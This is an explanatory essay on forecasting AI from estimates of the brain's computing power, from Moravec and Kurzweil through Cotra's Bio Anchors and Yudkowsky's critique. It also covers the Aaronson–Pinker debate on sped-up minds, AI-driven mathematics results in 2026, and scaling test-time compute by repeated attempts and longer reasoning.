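The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a estimate for the brain that was a hundred times higher, 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that this much computing would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. That would require the price to halve every ten months. Kurzweil expected such a pace because the trend had already sped up. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he wrote that computing per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

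Kurzweil thought the hardware might be ready by about 2020 and the complete software for a brain somewhat later, according to VentureBeat's *Our iPhones will soon be more intelligent than we are*. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, gives 2029 as his date for a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

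His best-known date, 2045, is when he expects progress to become too fast for unaided people to follow, an event he calls the Singularity. AI Impacts reconstructs the argument. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as ten billion human brains. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, then each year it adds

(10¹² ÷ 10³) × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations/s

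That is a billion times the capacity of all living people. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as expecting to "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold". He first treated operations per second as a requirement for intelligence, but here he treats them as a measure of it. Chess doesn't support this, because each doubling of a program's speed adds less playing strength than the one before.

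### Why computing looked like the bottleneck

Both men knew that a fast computer is useless without the right program. Moravec argued that researchers had not found the right programs because their computers were too slow. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful, but the ones available to AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second, because funding was tight and more groups had to share it. That was enough for a robot to track a white line, but following a road took a hundred times as much. After 1990, the power available to AI programs doubled every year, and programs that could transcribe speech and steer cars soon appeared.

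The method also tolerates large errors. If the estimate of the brain's operations per second is wrong by a factor of ten, the forecast date moves by 3.3 doublings, or five years if computing power doubles every 18 months. The brain also shows that some finite amount of computing is enough for human intelligence. Evolution had no foresight, so human engineers might be expected to find a workable design without needing thousands of times more computing than the brain uses.

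The history of AI gives further support. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes how, over 70 years, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods that could use far more computing overtook them. It happened in chess with deep search, and in Go with search combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Language models, which learn from text with very little built-in knowledge of grammar, have since continued the pattern.

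Sutton's argument is the best reason to take computing seriously in a forecast, but he predicts only which kind of method will work best as computing gets cheaper. He gives no figure for the brain and doesn't say how much computing any particular ability needs. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, asks what range of problems the lesson applies to. One of Sutton's examples also counts against Moravec's conversion. Early vision programs searched for edges, the task Moravec used to estimate the retina's computing power, and Sutton notes that researchers have discarded that approach for networks that work much better.

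### Later estimates for the brain

Counting operations leaves out the work of moving information around, which can slow a computer down badly, as supercomputers' low scores on HPCG show. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) therefore uses traversed edges per second, or TEPS. This unit comes from a supercomputer test that times how quickly a machine can follow the links in a huge random network. In the brain the links are synapses, the connections between neurons, and each signal that crosses a synapse counts as one traversal:

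1.8–3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1–2 signals/s = 0.18–6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The best computer on the test in November 2014 reached 0.23 × 10¹⁴, just inside this range. AI Impacts estimated that computing at the brain's level cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour, and that the price would fall below $100 an hour in seven to fourteen years.

The comparison isn't exact, because a computer can represent many different networks and a brain can't run the test. Still, it suggests that Moravec's figure was low. In a small sample of computers, AI Impacts (2015) found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. At that ratio, the brain's estimated TEPS would correspond to between 10¹⁶ and 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, at least a hundred times Moravec's estimate.

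Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants to reduce risks from AI, commissioned two more thorough studies. For the first, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the answer.

The mechanistic method estimates how many operations it would take to model the brain's workings in enough detail to do the same tasks. If between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second, and modelling each signal takes between one and 100 operations, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds that range plausible. He gives less weight to Moravec's functional method, which extrapolates from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Some newer neural network models of retinal cells also point to higher numbers.

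The limit method uses physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits/s

If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more operations than the number of bits it erases. The communication method, which like the TEPS estimate is based on traffic between neurons, gets only a brief discussion.

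Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. This assumes the right software, which may be very hard to create, and the most efficient software might need far less computing power. A range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is also wide for a forecast, since computers that double in speed every 18 months take 20 years to cross it.

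A supercomputer in 2020 could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 400 times Carlsmith's best guess for the brain, but nobody knew how to make it do what a brain does.

### From running a brain to training one

A modern AI system gets its software from training, which takes far more computing than running the finished system. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites uses about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore based the second study, the Bio Anchors report of 2020, on the total operations needed to train a system rather than the rate needed to run one.

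The calculation multiplies the operations needed for one training example by the number of examples. Cotra's model assumes, in the rounded figures that its critic Eliezer Yudkowsky gives, a network that uses 10¹⁶ operations per second and needs 10¹³ examples. If each example is a task that lasts a second, the total is

10¹⁶ operations/s × 1 s × 10¹³ examples = 10²⁹ operations

That is about a million times what GPT-3 took. If the system can learn only from tasks that last a year, the total rises to 3 × 10³⁶. Nobody knew which length was right, so Cotra took a weighted average over several such assumptions, which she called anchors. One anchor was the number of operations that all animals' brains performed over the course of evolution, mostly in tiny worms.

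She then estimated how fast computing prices would fall, spending would rise and algorithms would improve. Together these give the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of computing used multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

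### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, rejected all these forecasts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary conversation with the forecasters. He argued that the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the available computing. The brain is a single data point about how much computing evolution's design uses, and an AI of a different design could need much more or much less.

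Yudkowsky compares forecasting AI from operations per second to forecasting it from electric power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use operations just as differently, and that comparing operations seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either would use them.

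Yudkowsky was confident that a well-designed mind could need fewer operations than the brain. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once. A chip can do billions of steps one after another, and some problems take far fewer operations to solve that way. But a builder who doesn't know the right method could have far more computing than the brain and still fail. In 2007 the leading entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings combined 107 separate models. Yudkowsky says there was no standard way at the time to get better results by putting the same computing into one larger model.

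Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Cotra's report didn't depend on AI taking the route it described. He agreed that nobody would build transformative AI by brute-force training on year-long tasks, but argued that once such training becomes affordable, somebody will probably have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. He therefore treated the estimate as a soft upper limit on the date. He put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036.

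An upper limit needs far weaker assumptions than a best guess, so this is a good reply to the argument from watts, though it assumes that the brute-force route would work. Yudkowsky doubted this, and suspected that a model of GPT's design would level off at about what he expected of GPT-4, however large it was. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that something not too different from that design was a strong contender. Later models support Karnofsky's view, since they have gone far beyond GPT-4 and are still neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. But they also rely on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so nobody has tested the exact design Yudkowsky had in mind.

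Cotra's model combined the brain's figure with an estimate of how much less efficient AI would be than the brain. Cotra based that estimate on how other inventions compare with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In a comment that Alexander reposted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, although algorithms had changed enormously. The estimate therefore didn't depend on what people knew about building AI, which is a more specific version of Yudkowsky's complaint.

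### The forecasts in late 2026

Kurzweil's curve was too steep. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that, by his own data, $1,000 of hardware in 2023 fell short of 10¹⁶ calculations per second by a factor of a hundred. That is about 10¹⁴, the level Moravec expected before 2030.

| Forecast | What should have happened | What did happen | Date for human-level or transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
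| Moravec, 1998 | $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ instructions/s before 2030 | About 10¹⁴ in 2023 | 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations/s around 2023 | About 10¹⁴ in 2023 | 2029 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year | It grew 10.7-fold a year | Even odds by 2052 |

The match with Moravec is slightly overstated, because modern chips reach their highest speeds with less precise arithmetic than the computers of 1998 used. The largest machines passed all three estimates for the brain long ago. LineShine runs Linpack at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is 22,000 times Moravec's figure, 2,200 times Carlsmith's best guess and 220 times Kurzweil's. Brains are still far more power-efficient. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* notes that one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, roughly matches the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s estimate but draws 700 watts. The AI boom began before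 any machine could match that estimate on the brain's 20 watts.

AI is now close enough to human level in some fields that these dates look reasonable. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models succeed about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Robots lag well behind, as Moravec expected. In his 1998 paper, he pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising water slowly floods, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination among the highest peaks.

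Cotra's date now looks too late to most forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander attributes most of the error to her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who later updated her model, came close on spending and the price of computing, but they assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Effective compute takes almost 22 years to grow a trillionfold if it grows 3.6-fold every year, but under 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version, the forecast moved to 2030.

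Cotra had written that algorithmic progress was the part she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate of one halving every two to three years, because she thought progress on a broad task would be harder than on a narrow benchmark. This adjustment made the error larger, but even the unadjusted figure would have been much too low.

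Alexander considers the corrected result a success for the approach. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that averaging can't make up for including anchors that have no bearing on how people build AI, like the computing done by worms. It also argues that models improved faster than expected partly because they learned to reason for longer before answering, a kind of change Yudkowsky had warned about. A commenter there replied that this was a one-time gain worth about two years and didn't change the larger trend. Both sides have a point, but the corrected forecast of 2030 can't settle the dispute, because Crox made the correction after seeing the data and 2030 hasn't arrived.

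### How much a right date proves

Karnofsky argued that if human-level AI arrives within a decade or two of Moravec's dates, people should have more confidence in Moravec's reasoning. Moravec did much better than most people in 1988, who thought such machines were far off, and the many AI researchers of the 1990s who said they were centuries away.

But Moravec gave several dates, so crediting him with predicting the 2020s means choosing the forecast that worked out best. By his own account, he thought in 1974 that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could match the brain, which he then put at 10¹² operations per second, in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected a powerful enough supercomputer in about 20 years. His calculations for his 1988 book pointed to a powerful enough $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, though Yudkowsky's essay gives the book's date for strong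 AI as 2010, when supercomputers would be fast enough. Several supercomputers had passed the book's figure of 10¹³ by the early 2000s, and human-level AI didn't follow.

A much cruder rule would also have given that date. Yudkowsky cites the writer Charles Platt's joke that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, which in 1998 meant 2028. A correct date supports Moravec's reasoning only to the extent that people who reasoned differently would have predicted a different one, and someone who knew nothing about the retina could have predicted the same date.

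The way today's systems were built is stronger evidence, and it mostly counts against Moravec. The LessWrong reply to Alexander puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 50 times what a brain would perform in 30 years at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A computer running at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 16,000 years to do it. AI advanced because companies bought huge numbers of chips and ran them together, at a cost Moravec thought nobody would pay. This progress depended little on the year in which a $1,000 computer matched the brain.

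Yudkowsky excuses Moravec because, he argues, nobody in 1988 could have known how much computing training would take. By 1998 Moravec had partly foreseen this. His paper describes factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would learn from large sets of examples and then copy the results into every robot. He also saw that copying would let cheaper machines do more, but he did not account for the computing needed for training when he forecast a date. Even a machine a thousand times as fast as his estimate for the brain would have needed 16 years to train GPT-5.

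Cotra correctly expected companies to spend rapidly growing sums on training ever larger networks, but her median date looks some twenty years too late because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Her model is a better starting point than Moravec's for predicting what more computing will do next, even though his date may turn out to be closer.

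## Einstein sped up a thousandfold: the argument over speed alone

Moravec and Cotra estimated how much computing a machine would need to match a person. In June 2022, Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker argued on Aaronson's blog about what more speed would add once a machine had reached that level. Pinker had called the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, so in his view there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. For example, the same basketball strategy can be smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules.

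Aaronson answered with an example instead of a definition. Imagine an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. If nothing simpler works, it could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. Its builders give it all the physics that Einstein knew in 1904. Einstein published special relativity the next year and completed general relativity ten years after that, so the AI would need roughly

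1 year ÷ 1,000 ≈ 9 hours for special relativity

10 years ÷ 1,000 ≈ 4 days for general relativity

An Einstein sped up a thousandfold would think in a year whatever Einstein would have thought in a thousand years at his peak. Aaronson adds sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan and Jane Austen, along with thousands of copies that can talk to one another, and expects them to become the leading intellectual force on earth. He uses the example to show that at least one possible machine would deserve the name "superintelligence", so that only the engineering question remains. He doesn't expect anyone to build AI this way.

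### Speed and shortcuts

Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein's judgement in quantum physics was often poor, and in the early 1950s he wrote that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. A faster Einstein would have given the same advice in seconds instead of years. This is a fair point against treating genius as an all-purpose ability. But the commenter Mateus Araújo replied that a machine doesn't have to excel at everything to count as superintelligent, and that coming up with relativity in a couple of hours would be enough.

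Pinker's argument about search is more serious. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so he called a thousandfold speed-up a "rounding error" in the time needed to find the right one. As in chess, multiplying the speed only adds a fixed amount of depth. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a thousandfold speed-up adds about ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A program that had time to check every theory up to 100 bits long could check those up to about 110. Pinker concluded that science depends on searching the tiny part of the space where true theories are likely to be, and that this takes quality rather than speed.

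Another commenter objected that a search running a thousand times faster would finish in a thousandth of the time. That is also true, and whether it helps depends on how long the search would otherwise take. Cutting a search from 500 years to six months matters a great deal, but cutting one from 10²⁰ years to 10¹⁷ still leaves it too long to be useful.

Aaronson called Pinker's argument a "switcheroo". Aaronson's AI is a sped-up copy of Einstein with Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, so it doesn't search blindly. He didn't give it even better shortcuts because he wanted to assume nothing that might turn out to be impossible. This answers the "rounding error" objection, at least for problems that Einstein could have solved in a few centuries. But it also concedes much of what Pinker cares about, since the AI relies on Einstein's shortcuts for the hard part and speed only multiplies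 what it can do with them. The example therefore gives no reason to rate a mind by its speed when nobody knows how good its shortcuts are.

Einstein also might not have had enough good ideas to fill a thousand years. 4 gravitons' *Einstein-Years*, a physicist's response to the exchange, points out that he spent decades of his 76 years on a unified theory of physics and made no useful progress. The physicist attributes this to Einstein's interests rather than his age. His background, temperament and interests suited the problems of 1905 and 1915, but those same interests later led him to a theory that was never going to work. At a thousand times normal speed, he would have lived his whole life, including the unproductive decades, in four weeks. Aaronson had allowed that a thousand more years might add little, but thought this a radical view that needed arguing for. Einstein's career supports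 that view, though a single career can't settle the matter.

### A mediocre scientist and a fast dog

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who often writes about the limits of AI, proposed a different test in the comments on Aaronson's blog. He imagined a mediocre scientist from 1910, who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution, sped up a thousandfold. Davis expected "thousands of mediocre papers, and no great breakthroughs". The scientist might have had as high an IQ as Einstein, so the difference between them probably wasn't something that speed could supply.

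Davis applied the same reasoning to novels. A Jane Austen running a thousand times faster could have written *Pride and Prejudice* in minutes, but her next novel would not have been *Emma*, because a great novel draws on a lifetime of experience. Aaronson asked what Davis would say if the simulated Austen then wrote a thousand more novels, and literary scholars who had never read the real ones judged them just as good. His example assumes that the sped-up Austen could write such novels, which is what Davis doubts.

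Aaronson's better answer to both the mediocre scientist and Einstein's later years was to speed up a whole community of great thinkers. 4 gravitons accepts this version. Over a hundred years, many physicists produced the Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, which Einstein alone wouldn't have produced in that time. Newcomers with different backgrounds took up problems that older physicists had no feeling for. A simulated community would need some way to produce such newcomers, and copying one mind may not be enough.

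The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had made a similar point in 1993, in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He called a human-like mind that runs very fast "weakly" superhuman and suspected that a stronger kind would be profoundly different. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. Vinge clearly thought it wouldn't, though he added that the result might be different if the dog's mind were cleverly rewired first.

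Extra time is more useful to a person than to a dog, which helps Aaronson's case. A person with a pencil can follow an argument too long to hold in mind, learn a method from a book and improve on it. A fast person might even use the extra time to design a better mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues along these lines in *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, and a collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects. Bostrom thinks any of the three could eventually develop the technology to create the others, so they may be able to achieve the same things in the long run. Until then, a mind with better ideas may solve problems that a merely faster one can't.

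Aaronson's Einstein is what Bostrom calls a speed superintelligence. In the second round of the debate, Aaronson described something closer to a quality superintelligence, a mind as far beyond von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond an average person. He saw no reason why evolution should have come close to the physical limit, since the birth canal and the food supply had both restricted brain size. This may well be right, but it supports the possibility of better minds and gives little evidence of what faster ones could do.

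### Waiting for experiments

Even a mind with excellent shortcuts has to wait for data. Pinker pointed out that the physical world limits how fast particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials can run, and concluded that "Speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold." Aaronson had partly conceded this in his original example, where the simulated Einstein proposes experiments to human physicists and waits for the results. To an Einstein running at a thousand times normal speed, a one-week experiment would feel like 19 years.

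The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the general problem in 1967, in a paper about computers with many processors. If some steps of a job can't go any faster, they limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Let s be the share of the original time that the slow steps take, and k the factor by which everything else speeds up:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

Suppose experiments take 10% of a research project and thinking takes the other 90%. Thinking a thousand times faster gives

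1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 9.9

A ten-year project with one year of experiments would then take a year and about three days. More speed would barely help after that, because it could save at most those three days.

| Share of time spent on experiments | Overall speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Overall speed-up if thinking is 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 10.0 |
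| 1% | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 |
| None | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Amdahl's law assumes that the fast thinker runs the same experiments as the slow one. But a thinker with 19 subjective years to plan each week-long experiment might need far fewer experiments, or might find the answer in existing data. Araújo argued in the comments that special relativity rested only on Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, which he dated to 1862, so a good enough mind could have found it 43 years before Einstein did. He somewhat overstates the case, because experiments on the speed of light in the 1880s helped convince physicists that something was wrong with the older picture. Still, some of the delay surely came from a lack of ideas.

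The fullest account of what limits a sped-up mind is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei borrows from economics to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much one gains by adding intelligence while everything else stays the same. He names five things that could limit those gains. First, cells and animals grow at their own pace. Second, data may not exist, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Third, some systems are so chaotic that even a superb mind could predict them only slightly further ahead. Fourth, laws, habits and clinical trials constrain what people can do. Fifth, nobody can break the laws of physics.

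Amodei expects these limits to be severe at first, but thinks that intelligence will gradually get around many of them, for example by replacing some animal studies with better laboratory methods. He gives the gene-editing tool CRISPR as a case where the world wasn't the bottleneck. Biologists had known about this part of bacterial immune systems since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That tenfold speed-up is about what Amdahl's law gives when experiments take a tenth of the time, though Amodei reached it by judgement and not from the formula. He sells the technology, yet his estimate is surprisingly modest for someone who imagines millions of AI geniuses working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

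### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians need no accelerators or clinical trials, so their subject is close to the bottom row of the table. It is therefore a good place to find out what machine thinking can do when the world isn't holding it back. In 2022, Aaronson named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, as one of the feats after which the future would belong more to AIs than to people. (The others were designing new kinds of fusion reactor and writing literary masterpieces by the thousand.)

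Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude models on 20 November 2026. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) reports that Alpöge posted a four-page announcement and 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that people and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, so the rate was at least 68 times the earlier average. It was 16 times the rate in the best earlier year, which had four. A count of famous problems exaggerates the progress of mathematics as a whole, because AI companies went looking for famous problems. Even so, nothing like it had happened before, and the missing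 experiments are probably part of the reason.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is a good case for examining whether speed explains problem-solving ability, because its solution could in principle have come from trying one possibility after another. It concerns maps that move every point of a space to a new position by formulas that use only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches the space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, no two points very close together can land in the same place. The conjecture implied that, for such a map, no two points could land in the same place, however far apart they were.

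On 20 July 2026 Alpöge announced a map in three dimensions that refutes the Jacobian conjecture. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to the same point. Anyone can check this in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

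In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026), one of the world's leading mathematicians, explains why the map looked like a miracle. A typical formula of this size has 120 coefficients to adjust, but 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must cancel exactly. Tao therefore thought the map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

A rough count supports him. The map has three formulas, so there are 360 coefficients to choose. All of those in the actual counterexample are whole numbers between −12 and 12, which leaves 25 options for each:

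25³⁶⁰ ≈ 10⁵⁰³ possible maps

A program a thousand times faster would still need as long as the slower one would take to check 10⁵⁰⁰ maps, so Pinker's "rounding error" is exactly right here. Claude Fable must have had some way to skip almost all the possibilities. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* similarly says that the difficulty lay in finding a good way through an enormous search space. Mathematicians have since explained the counterexample geometrically, so there was a pattern to exploit. Aaronson can reply that he meant exactly this kind of machine, one with good shortcuts.

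The low cost of the results also suggests that brute force played a small part. In August 2026 OpenAI used an early version of its model Astra to solve ten major open problems. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi, quotes the company as saying that the text the model generated to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000.

A much larger release followed on 6 October, with 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI reports in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

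*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that three hours of the model's work corresponds to between one and 20 million tokens. At two-thirds of a word per token and 238 words a minute, a person would need between about 50 and 930 hours to read that much, or up to six months of full-time work. Specialists had spent far longer than that on many of the problems. The comparison is loose, because people do much of their thinking without words and the three hours don't include the computing used to train the model. But if the model had only been faster than a specialist, and no better, it would be hard to explain how it got its results with so little work. It probably had better ideas, a wider knowledge of mathematics, or both.

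The success rate was lower than the number of papers suggests. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Leech and colleagues report full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems it tried. One of the most important results, which narrowed the region where the Riemann hypothesis could fail, didn't come from the standard procedure. It came six weeks before Alpöge's proof, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. The hardest problems may therefore still benefit from a great deal of computing.

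Counterexamples are the results one would most expect from fast trial and error, but they made up only 21% of the October release. djbinder found that they made up a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

Some of the proofs don't look like the work of a faster human. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, Aaronson's wife, reacted to a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked towards for much of her career. The conjecture implies that for many problems, such as dividing a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, no efficient method can beat the approximations people already have. The proof relies on a newly invented code, a way of representing information with built-in redundancy, and she called it "some alien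 craziness". She still thinks there might be a proof that uses a more natural code, and a faster version of her would presumably have tried that kind of code first.

In the same release, the model answered a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. Greater speed wouldn't have helped experts who used it to try to prove the wrong answer.

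Mathematics may have no experiments, but it still has a slow step if people are to understand the results. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet, and Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without an AI's help. Computers can check a proof quickly once someone has translated it into Lean, but somebody still has to confirm that the translated statement matches the original problem. OpenAI had translated proofs for 42% of the problems by the time Leech and colleagues wrote. If a proof takes three hours to find and a specialist needs three months to absorb it, finding it a thousand times faster saves less than three hours. Aaronson expects practical uses to follow once mathematicians have understood the new ideas, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI too.

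## Language models given more computing time per problem

Users can now pay to speed up a language model, much as Aaronson imagined speeding up Einstein. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces an optional fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price. An answer that would have taken ten minutes can arrive in four, but it is no more likely to be right, because fast mode runs the same model. The extra speed changes which problems the model can solve only if there is a deadline, or if the user uses the saved time for more reasoning or another attempt.

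Test-time compute is the computing a trained model spends on one problem, and there are two basic ways to increase it. One is to let the model reason for longer. This work is serial because each token depends on the tokens before it, and reasoning that is ten times as long takes roughly ten times as long to write. The other is to make many separate attempts. These can run in parallel on different chips, so a hundred attempts need a hundred times as much computing but can finish almost as soon as one.

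### Repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 1%, 250 attempts give 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%.

| Chance per attempt | 250 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
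| 10% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 92% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models many attempts at each problem. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a programming model, fixed 15.9% of a set of real software problems in one attempt. With 250 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt passed the tests on 56% of them. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

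These figures also show that the problems varied widely in difficulty. If every problem had had a 15.9% chance of being solved per attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Even at 1%, only 8% of the problems would have remained unsolved. The actual share was 44%, so most of those problems must have had a chance well below 1%.

All eight models in the Pythia family scored zero on a set of competitive programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% with the same number of attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. One of the smallest Pythia models did go from 0.27% to 57% on mathematics problems, but the test checked only final answers, so some of those successes were probably lucky guesses.

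Generating 10,000 answers to a problem is of little use unless someone can identify a right one. Programs can test software solutions, although Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of their software problems gave inconsistent verdicts on the same solution. Their mathematics problems had no automatic check that worked without knowing the answer. When they raised the number of attempts by Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000, the share of mathematics problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they used methods such as choosing the most common answer, or the one that a second network scored highest, the largest increase in the share answered correctly was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Choosing the most common answer will usually miss a right answer that appears once in a thousand attempts, because a wrong answer will be more common.

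Which model performs better with a given amount of computing also depends on the task. With the same number of operations, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 solved more of the mathematics problems than the 70-billion-parameter version, because it could make more attempts. On competitive programming, the larger model almost always did better.

### Longer reasoning

In 2024 OpenAI published a chart for o1, its first reasoning model, that plotted accuracy on a mathematics contest against the computing used per question. Accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% as the computing grew a hundredfold. The line was nearly straight on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each tenfold increase in computing added about 30 percentage points.

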